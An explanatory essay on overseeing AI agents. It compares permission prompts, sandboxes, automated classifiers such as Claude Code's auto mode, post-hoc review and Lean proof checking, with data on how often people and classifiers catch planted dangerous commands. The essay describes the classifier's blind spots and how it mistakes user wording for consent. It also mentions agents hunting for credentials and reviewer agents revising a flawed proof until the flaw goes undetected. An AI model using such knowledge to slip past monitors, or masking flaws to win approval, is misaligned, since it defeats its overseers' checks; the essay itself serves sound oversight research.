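# Oversight built into AI-assisted work, compared with monitoring after deployment

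## What separates built-in oversight from later monitoring?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as files, databases, email or a web browser. Companies use agents to write software, search records and answer customers. Because agents take actions, their mistakes can have effects outside the conversation, such as a deleted file or a letter sent to the wrong person. In built-in oversight, the people overseeing an agent put checks inside its work, so that a step takes effect only after a person or a program approves it. In after-the-fact monitoring, they let the agent work, keep records of what it did, and search those records for failures.

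### An email with the wrong data in it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a customer writes to a company to ask why her bill went up, and an employee passes the question to an AI agent. The agent searches the customer database, opens two records with the same surname, drafts a reply and sends it. The next morning, the customer reports that the email contains another person's address and payment history.

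A tool call is a request through which an agent acts outside itself. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives fund transfers, database queries, operating system commands and delegating work to other agents as examples. The email case has four tool calls: the search, the opening of each record, and the sending. The trace is the recorded sequence of these calls, with any approvals and results. A checkpoint is a point where work stops until a person or system lets it continue. If a window had shown the employee the question "Send this email?", it would have been a permission prompt, which is a checkpoint where the user approves one tool call. An automated reviewer, which is a separate model or rule system that allows, blocks or escalates an action, could have been used at the same point.

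Whether built-in oversight or later monitoring would have caught the error depends on what it checked. The agent had good reason to email the first customer, and the company may well have allowed it to open the second customer's record. The harm came from putting data from that record into the email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to limit what agents may do, distinguishes checks on a single proposed call and its contents from checks that relate a call to earlier ones. A rule that emails may go only to existing customers would have allowed this message, even if it was applied before sending. A check that traced the address in the draft back to the record it came from could have stopped it.

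### After deployment, after the action, after the harm

Much writing on AI governance uses "after" to mean after release. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, used "post-deployment monitoring" to cover everything from incident monitoring to field studies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes post-deployment assessment as watching and reviewing systems in use to compare real outcomes with earlier risk analyses. This assessment uses data on where companies have integrated a model and how people use the resulting applications, along with reports of impacts and incidents. The EU's AI Act has a similar concept for high-risk systems, "post-market monitoring", which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains as evaluating a system's performance once it has entered the market.

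Distinguishing checks by when they happen relative to an action and its harm is more useful than asking whether they happen after deployment. For example, an agent that a company has used for a year may show a permission prompt before sending an email that would disclose confidential information. The prompt and any investigation of a disclosure both happen after deployment, but only the prompt could prevent the disclosure.

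In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two nested periods. The longer one is runtime for the provider, the organisation that develops the system, and lasts from release to retirement. Within it, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, repeats a shorter cycle of setting up, operating and inspecting. A weekly review of sent emails therefore happens after operation for the deployer but during runtime for the provider. Baum and Laux consider a human check live if the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed. If the company holds all the agent's emails until five o'clock and a supervisor reads the batch before releasing it, the review comes hours after the drafting but before the emails are sent.

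In studies of programmers, "after" can also mean after the agent has finished its run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents and found four forms of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and "post hoc review" once the run is over. If nobody has added the code to the product yet, it has not affected any customer, so a developer who reads it then is still doing built-in oversight. The same is true of an employee who finds the agent's draft in a folder and sends it herself.

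Harm can also come later than the action that causes it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, note that banks sometimes miss fraud as it happens but catch it early enough to reverse the transaction. Recalling an email before the recipient opens it would work the same way. Asking for approval after an agent has done something irreversible is pointless, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control".

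### Who does the overseeing

The timing of oversight does not determine who checks whom. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

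This definition limits oversight to deliberate human activity. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned the job to somebody, so the customer who reported the disclosure was not an overseer. Her complaint was a signal that the company's overseers could act on or ignore. Because oversight is a human activity, an automated reviewer counts only as technology that supports it. Built-in oversight in the wider sense also includes checks that run with nobody present.

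Gaube and colleagues then divide the setting into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer includes the task, the AI system, any people who work with it and the organisation's rules for the work. The oversight layer includes the job of reducing risk, the technology and people assigned to it, and the organisation around them. Their example is a hospital where an AI tool flags bleeding in head scans. The radiologist who uses the tool belongs to the task layer, while the senior radiologist who audits decisions and the safety officer who watches for declining accuracy belong to the oversight layer. In the email case, the task is to answer the customer, and the task layer also includes the agent, the employee and the company's rules on customer data. The job of the oversight layer might be to prevent disclosures, and the layer might also include a permission prompt and a log, a team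 leader and a privacy officer, and the hours the company gives them for oversight.

One person can hold a role in both layers. The employee uses the agent, and when the prompt appears she also oversees it.

The oversight layer divides into at least three types. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for problems in the system's work, often in aggregate, and corrects them by retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the task, the staff or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. These types differ more in purpose than in timing. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as monitoring in real time too, although in their example a compliance officer acts after the event, using patient reports to order retraining.

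The preconditions for successful monitoring and intervention make the permission prompt easier to judge. To monitor, an overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and a practical way to act at that moment. A prompt that shows only the recipient and subject line lets the employee stop the email but gives her no reason to, because the stranger's address appears further down in the email's text.

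### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood divide the field differently. They call all of it "supervision" and split it into control and oversight. Control is operational and happens before or during the system's work. It includes programmed limits, sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can do little damage), human approval and shutdown procedures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to management and governance. Control is meant to prevent failures, while oversight detects them, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. When oversight is meant to prevent something, it has to work through a control. For instance, an alarm for unusual behaviour prevents nothing until somebody uses a control to stop the system.

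The distinction depends partly on how the system is defined, as Manheim and Homewood show with the example of a factory where machines make a product and a human inspector rejects the faulty pieces. If the system is the machinery alone, the inspector oversees it from outside and repairs its failures, but if the system includes the inspector, the same person is a control inside it. They treat the choice as a management decision about how to document the system, one that affects how people then run it.

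Applied to the email case, the two vocabularies give the following result.

| Check | When it acts | Layer of human oversight | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that the agent may open only the record of the customer who wrote | Before the action | Part of the task layer; systemic overseers can change it | Control |
| Automated reviewer that traces the data in the draft | Before the action | Technology for the real-time layer | Control |
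| Permission prompt to the employee | Before the action | Real-time | Control |
| Supervisor who reads held emails in a batch | Before the action | Real-time | Either, as with the factory inspector |
| Recall of an unopened email | After the action, before the harm | Real-time | Oversight that repairs |
| Team leader's monthly review of traces | After the action | Systemic | Oversight |
| Privacy officer's investigation of the complaint | After the harm | Compliance | Oversight |

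Researchers' terms differ most over the permission prompt. For Gaube and colleagues, the employee who answers it can be doing real-time oversight, while Manheim and Homewood class human approval as control. Baum and Laux would call it a "gate" because no email goes out until she clicks, which makes her a working part of the process. Oversight in their sense requires a "switch", a person outside the process who can stop something that would otherwise run, such as an email that will be sent in sixty seconds unless she vetoes it. She may hold both positions, but they warn that this invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. An employee who approves emails without judgment is not overseeing the process, even though she is part of it.

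Manheim and Homewood count attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses as oversight, because the work belongs to governance. Such testing also fits poorly into a definition built around monitoring a system's operation and intervening in it. When a company reports that its agent is "under human oversight", the phrase could refer to pre-release testing, an approval click or an annual audit. Manheim and Homewood want the developer or deployer to name the risk, describe the oversight method and argue that the method is enough for that risk.

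### The case for checking first, and the case for checking later

The best argument for built-in checks is that some actions can't be undone. Once a customer has read a stranger's payment history, an audit can't reverse the disclosure. Later review helps the victim only if someone detects the failure and can still reverse it or reduce its effects. In the email case, detection depended on a recipient who took the trouble to write. A good check before sending can prevent the disclosure without relying on a recipient to report it.

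The person making the early check also has more context. When the prompt appears, the employee still remembers who wrote and what she asked, and can see why a second record does not belong in the answer. An auditor three months later has to reconstruct all that, and can do so only if the company recorded enough. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a similar problem. They found finished code hard to review because they had not written it, and they had to reread it after every correction by the agent, so some preferred to settle the design with the agent first. This evidence is modest, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, the interviews date from July and August 2025, and interviews cannot establish how many errors each approach catches.

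An early check does not have to be slow. Uchibeke, of the company APort Technologies, tested software that checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs, and measured a median time of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 trials. The software also produces a signed record of every decision, so it can be used for both prevention and later audit.

Built-in checks are limited by what people can foresee. Manheim and Homewood point out that control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot, and few people are available to do that. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves each one, she gains little by delegating, and there is evidence that human approval often fails as a safeguard even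 when people give it.

Later review can find harms that don't show up in any single action. Suppose the same agent treats students' requests for supervision as low-priority mail and declines them. Each refusal may be defensible, but after some weeks the students have no supervisor, and only someone who reads the refusals together can see this. In the customer-service case, one leaked address looks like a slip, but a reviewer who reads thirty traces might find that the agent opens the wrong record whenever two customers share a surname. The company can then fix that fault for every future email.

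A later reviewer can also be independent, whereas the employee asked for the email and wants the matter closed. When a front-line worker must also act as overseer, Baum and Laux recommend that someone at the systemic or compliance level provide the distance the worker lacks. Outsiders also contribute facts. The recipient, for example, knew at a glance that the address was not hers.

Later review can find failures that nobody had written a rule for. Manheim and Homewood write that even when it comes too late to prevent a particular failure, it gives managers a reason to reduce risk beforehand, helps prevent repetition, and warns other firms. These benefits depend on honest disclosure, and firms have incentives not to look too hard. Manheim and Homewood also consider such methods insufficient to prevent a loss of control over AI systems, which worries them most where accidents can kill.

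Baum and colleagues conclude that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of an agent, while reviewing aggregates is too coarse to prevent the harm. The first objection is convincing when a human must approve every step, but much weaker when an automated check takes a fraction of a second or a prompt appears only if a draft contains data from a second customer's record. Their own remedy leaves room for such checks and prompts. The person responsible sets rules, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, inspects the trace afterwards, and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues present this as a normative account and leave the question of whether systems can satisfy it to experiments. In the email case, the privacy officer would trace the complaint to the second record, the company would forbid messages that carry data from any record but the recipient's, and the automated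 reviewer would apply that rule to the next draft before it is sent.

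## Which checks can be built into joint work with AI?

Suppose a developer at the company whose agent confused two customers with the same surname asks a coding agent to fix the fault. The coding agent has to make the customer search use account numbers, test the change and prepare it for the company's shared code. The change can go through six checks before it affects a customer. A seventh kind of check, in which a computer verifies the finished result step by step, is easier to follow in mathematics. The checks stop different mistakes because they let the checker see different things.

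### Limits on access

Before the agent starts, the developer decides what it can access. She might run it in a sandbox that has a copy of the code but no customer data or internet connection. Nobody then has to judge individual requests, because the sandbox blocks an attempt to open the real customer database whether the agent misunderstood the task, had a good reason, or followed an instruction that an attacker planted in a file.

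An access limit doesn't stop an agent from misusing data it is permitted to use. It would not have prevented the misdirected email if the agent had permission to open both records. Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, writes in its engineering account *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that any task requiring the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. If the tests for the repair need to download a software package, the developer has to allow network access, which the agent may be able to use for something else.

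### Approving a plan and approving single actions

The agent might next propose a plan to find the search function, replace the surname match, write tests and run them. The developer sees the whole approach while it is still easy to change. She may notice that some old accounts have no number, which she would be unlikely to spot from a series of separate commands.

Google's system for research mathematicians starts with a similar check. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace where a coordinating agent discusses the problem with the user, then proposes a research question and goals. In the paper's example, the user asks for changes to the wording, and the other agents start work only after she has approved the goals.

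When the developer approves a plan, she can't see the code because it hasn't been written yet. Her approval also doesn't ensure that the agent will carry out each step as she imagined.

Asking the user to approve each action covers part of that gap. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). The user sees the exact command and can refuse it, but a command to run a script is harder to judge than one to delete a folder, because its effect depends on what the script contains. Because prompts arrive one at a time, the user may also approve several commands that look harmless but together do harm.

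Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents and 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic grants that most commands are probably safe, but still interprets the low figure as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. The comparison is weak evidence of this, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a routine command does. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

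### Automated review in Claude Code's auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and at first left it optional for enterprise customers. Anthropic has published enough of the design for readers to trace the repair through it.

Permission rules run first. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, need no further review, so the agent can open the search function at once. The user's own narrow rules also apply, such as one that allows a code formatter. But if the developer once allowed all Python commands because she was tired of prompts, auto mode suspends that rule, since otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewer. The rule stays in her settings file and applies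 again when she leaves auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of over-broad rules will always be incomplete.

Edits inside the project folder also go ahead without review. The developer can inspect and undo them through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each one. These include shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project, and handing work to a subagent (a second agent that does part of the job). The classifier first answers only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it evaluates the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the slower second stage only on those that were flagged.

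The default policy has more than twenty block rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier then applies a few exceptions for routine actions and checks what the user has authorised. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, while a person who sees only "run this script" has much less information.

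Suppose the test needs two customers with the same surname, and the agent searches the configuration files for a database password so that it can copy real records. Anthropic gives a very similar search for credentials as an example of what auto mode should block. When the search is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. It can then invent two customers or ask the developer for test data. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If it is running without an interface, it has nobody to ask, so it ends the process.

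Anthropic designed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's permission. A developer who wanted to send them would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue for its own action, and the results of tool calls, because they can contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text, but doesn't withhold it.

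Because of the missing information, the classifier can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel "job abc123" found that name in a search or made it up. Anthropic has since restored some of this information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the state of the code repository. It also checks whether code is going to a public, private or trusted destination, because whether an upload is a leak can depend on where it goes.

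The classifier let through 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, is not permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

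Even a perfect version of this classifier would not show that the repair works, because new code could satisfy every rule and still pick the wrong customer for a different reason.

### Questions from the agent

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, without being blocked. During the repair, it might ask which account number to use after two business customers have merged. The developer sees the problem as the agent describes it, and her answer can prevent a misunderstanding from affecting all the later work. She doesn't get that chance if the agent fails to notice the problem. Zheng and colleagues found that current models' judgment about how to handle unexpected difficulties falls far short of what people can do and expect.

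Their system supplements that judgment with a fixed rule. An agent that writes code can't mark it as finished until the tests pass and a separate reviewer agent accepts it. In their example, a search program is too slow to find the result, and the reviewer keeps rejecting it. The coordinating agent then asks the mathematician for a better way to discard unpromising cases. Because the rule brings the difficulty to her attention, she depends less on the agent to admit that it is stuck. She can also send suggestions while other agents keep working.

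### Review before a result is accepted

The finished repair goes to a colleague as a pull request, a proposed change not yet merged into the shared code. The colleague sees all the changed code and the test results, and can reject the change. He might find that the new search fails for customers with two accounts, a fault that permission rules are not meant to catch.

A pull request contains only the proposed change. If the agent deleted another team's data during the run, the code may not show it, and rejecting the code won't restore the data. So checks on individual actions are still necessary. They also keep the agent from bypassing the colleague's review. For example, auto mode's default rules block it from putting code directly into the main shared version.

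Some companies now have people review agents' work mainly after it is finished. According to Anthropic, engineers at Adobe receive finished pull requests from agents that maintain pricing and promotional pages, and the robotics company Nuro has agents work overnight and return pull requests for review by morning. Fewer approval prompts during the work can mean more to review later. Auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more productive to begin with.

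The design of the review screen affects how people understand the job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee a language model that had marked two exercises with 41 student answers each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the model's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant knew the task was oversight but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

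The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer and kept a single button for finishing the task. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. All four wanted to sort or group the answers so that an overseer could focus on the important ones, and three wanted to see the model's confidence. These sessions gave Faas and colleagues the idea of a screen with a "change grading" button and no "accept" button.

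A permission prompt is built around the button that the paper designs removed. That is a reason to look for other designs, but only weak evidence that they work better, because the study did not measure whether the paper designs helped anyone find more errors. A list that starts with the model's least certain answers would also put its confident mistakes at the bottom.

In mathematics, a document's appearance can also mislead reviewers. Zheng and colleagues observed that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour, while language models can typeset a weak argument flawlessly. Their system therefore presents its output as a working document, with margin notes that give the sources of claims and highlights that mark passages where the AI reviewers got stuck.

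### Supervising the process

Most of the action checks described so far test whether a step is permitted, whereas process supervision tests whether each step is a sound part of solving the problem. People divide a task into steps they can understand, then check those steps or train a system on them. Under outcome supervision, they judge or train the system by its final results.

A review of the evidence on a medical treatment, for example, divides fairly well into steps that define the patients and the benefit in question, find studies, remove those with poor methods, and combine the rest. A doctor can check each step now, even if it would take years to learn whether the advice helped anyone. The same argument applies to long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where results arrive too late to guide the work or never arrive.

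Advocates of process supervision also see it as a protection against gaming. If developers reward a system for results that look good, it can learn to make bad results look good. Checking the system's reasoning makes this harder, provided the checkers understand the steps.

When a task is divided, the final result can be wrong even if every step passes its check, for instance when a sound search for studies of adults is used to produce advice for children. Competition also pushes developers towards training a whole system for its final result, an approach that has already displaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. Critics add that human attention is limited and might be better used to specify the desired outcome.

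Some problems can't be divided into steps in advance. Zheng and colleagues write that in research mathematics, finding the right sequence of steps is often the same as solving the problem. A supervisor who insisted on approving every step beforehand would mostly get solutions of a kind she could already outline.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby, an early user, asked the system about an open problem in group theory, and it began separate attempts to prove and disprove the claim. A reviewer agent found a flaw in the first proof, and the system marked it as incorrect. Lackenby read the rejected draft anyway, thought its strategy very clever, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The reviewer agent was right about the flaw, but a more rigid process could have lost the idea by not keeping the rejected draft where Lackenby could read it. He thought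 the system worked best for users who know the area.

### How a proof assistant checks each step

A finished proof divides into steps, even when nobody could have planned how to find it, so computers can check mathematics more completely than most other work. A proof about all whole numbers covers every one of them, unlike the tests for the customer search, which cover only the cases someone thought to include.

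Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines "even": a whole number $n$ is even if there is a whole number $k$ such that $n = k + k$. The formal statement is then that for all whole numbers $a$ and $b$, if $a$ and $b$ are even, $a + b$ is even. The proof has three steps:

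1. Because $a$ is even, there is a whole number $k$ with $a = k + k$.
2. Because $b$ is even, there is a whole number $m$ with $b = m + m$.
3. Therefore $a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)$, which has the form that the definition requires.

The third step rearranges a sum, so the proof must cite rules of addition already in Lean's library or call a routine that works out the details. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check, confirms that everything follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and basic rules of logic. If the author had written $k - m$ in the third step, the kernel would have rejected the proof, however eloquent its wording. People don't all have to trust a single kernel, because Lean's website lists a public benchmark of independent proof checkers.

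The AI co-mathematician has no such check, and all its proofs are informal. Several reviewer agents examine each report for logic, references and code, and the report is final only when they all approve it. The same reviewers return in each round. Zheng and colleagues report two ways this can fail. An agent that can't repair a flaw may revise the argument until the reviewers no longer detect it, which produces a false consensus. The agents may also never agree, and the reasoning may get worse with each revision. When this seems likely, the coordinating agent can mark the work as unfinished and show the user a warning.

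With Lean, revising the prose can't produce a false consensus, but Lean needs far more preparation than informal review. Someone has to express every definition and argument in Lean's language, and existing libraries do not cover all of mathematics. Informal reviewers can start on a rough draft. After Lackenby generalised his result and added examples, he sent the paper back for a last review, which found two minor problems.

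### Formalised and unformalised results at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the release of results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Only some of the proofs had passed through Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

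A reader can rerun the check on a formalised result and then concentrate on whether the formal statement is the right one. An unformalised result needs an expert who can follow every step of the argument. OpenAI had already acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness on another set of research problems was hard to establish without expert review.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three because of errors. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived papers used. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. A faithful formalisation would have failed at the wrong sign, before the derived papers could rely on the argument.

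Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he was concerned that more than half of the proofs had no Lean verification. His caution is reasonable, but the release does not show how much more often unformalised proofs are wrong. Some areas of mathematics are easier to formalise than others, so the formalised and unformalised proofs probably differ in more than whether they were checked in Lean.

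When OpenAI formalised its results matters as much as the share it formalised. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented a much smaller set in August. According to the company's description, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised the results. Formalisation could still act as a built-in check because it came before publication.

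In October OpenAI published the whole collection and promised to add formalisations as it obtained them. So for most of the main results, any Lean check would come after publication, when other mathematicians might already be building on them. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

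Lean checks a proof against its formal statement, which may differ from what the author meant. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square. The statement is true because there are no such primes, but it is useless. In a longer formalisation, a contradictory assumption or a mistake in a definition can make a hard conjecture trivial in the same way.

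People therefore still need to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which is usually much less work than checking the whole argument. For example, the August results described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) ran to 249 pages, and each came with a formal proof that a machine could recheck.

Other projects look for faulty statements directly. In TauCetiProject, a Lean project, AI reviewers check proposed additions for incorrect formalisations and vacuously true statements. *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of formally stated problems, invites contributors to correct statements that don't match the original mathematics.

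Testing small cases can also reveal errors in a conjecture. When the mathematician Gergely Bérczi gave the AI co-mathematician a conjecture about a sequence of coefficients, one of its agents calculated examples before attempting a proof. Zheng and colleagues report that the conjecture failed for $n = 1$ and $n = 2$ but appeared to hold for larger values, so the system changed the statement and then looked for a proof.

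The Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI released both for its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean verification did not match the written argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, readers could not rely on the Lean check as verification of the paper's argument.

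Mathematicians also want more from a paper than correctness. Experts told Scientific American that two of the August results used ideas from recent work without proper citation. After the October release, a mathematician wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean check doesn't cover attribution or readability, so a paper with a valid formal proof still needs a human referee.

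## How well do people and automated reviewers catch errors before they take effect?

Few checks on an agent's work are as certain as Lean's check of a proof. To test a reviewer, researchers usually plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer stops. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Both rates matter because a reviewer who blocks every action has a miss rate of zero but also blocks all the harmless ones.

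### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published a comparison of auto mode with people answering permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

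The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
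| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a block from either the person or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, 943 commands (89.6%) would have been stopped, 0.6 percentage points more than with auto mode alone.

In this test, testers and auto mode mostly missed the same commands, although a common defence of a second check is that people and machines make different mistakes. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses instead of 6. Six catches are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they don't support the hope that a person clicking through prompts will make up for what the machine misses.

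Who has the final say matters much more. If auto mode had sent every command it flagged to the tester for a decision, and the testers had made the same decisions as in the study, the two together would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13%. The actual share would probably be higher, because a warning would make people look harder.

People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands more quickly from the start. Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

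The study has several weaknesses, which bias the result in different directions. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing by clicking "yes", and a developer with her own database at stake might read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous.

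Planting the commands may have made the task easier for auto mode, because its classifier compares each action with what the user asked for, and a planted command is unrelated to the surrounding work. In real sessions, dangerous actions tend to arise from the task. Anthropic's post also doesn't give the number of distinct commands or the false alarm rate for either people or the classifier in this test. If the vendor used only a few commands, the 1,053 sessions provide a lot of evidence about people but much less about the classifier.

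None of this seems likely to reverse a gap of 75 percentage points for commands of this kind. The 89% is a much less reliable guide to how auto mode performs elsewhere. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it would still have let 11% of these commands through. He would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

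From May to June 2026, Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from customers who allow such analysis, looking only at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

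These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag minor issues more readily in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if auto mode is no safer. People also choose their mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison therefore adds only a little support to the experiment's result.

### What approval and interruption rates can show

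Anthropic reported in its earlier engineering account that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August it put the figure at 97%. An approval rate reveals little about the quality of review unless we know how many requests deserved a refusal. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $h$ the share of harmful requests that people reject, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that they reject. The overall rejection rate is then

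$$r = b\,h + (1-b)\,f.$$

For permission prompts, $r$ is 3%. This could reflect perfect performance, if 3% of commands were harmful and users rejected exactly those, or terrible performance, if users rejected 3% of commands at random. The experiment with planted commands avoids this ambiguity because the researchers know that the command is harmful and can measure $h$ directly.

Nobody has published such a measurement for plans. Users reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for prompts, but much of that could be $f$, rejections of safe plans that the user didn't want.

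There are still decent reasons to expect users to review plans better than commands. Plans arrive less often, they are in ordinary prose, and users read them while thinking about the goal. The claim is plausible but untested. A direct test would put the same fault, such as deleting a table that another team uses, into a plan for half of the participants and into a command for the other half. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists review of plans before execution among the oversight methods that major agent platforms have converged on. This is evidence that vendors believe in the method, but it doesn't show how many errors the method catches.

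Interruptions are another possible sign of attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the period when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is the work between when the agent starts and when it stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

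Anthropic interprets the two trends as users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions slight. The switch is probably real, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more errors. Someone who has turned off approval prompts has few other ways to step in, so she would interrupt more often even if she paid no closer attention.

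Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Interruption is badly suited to preventing sudden harm. A user has time to stop an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a deletion may finish before she has read the command.

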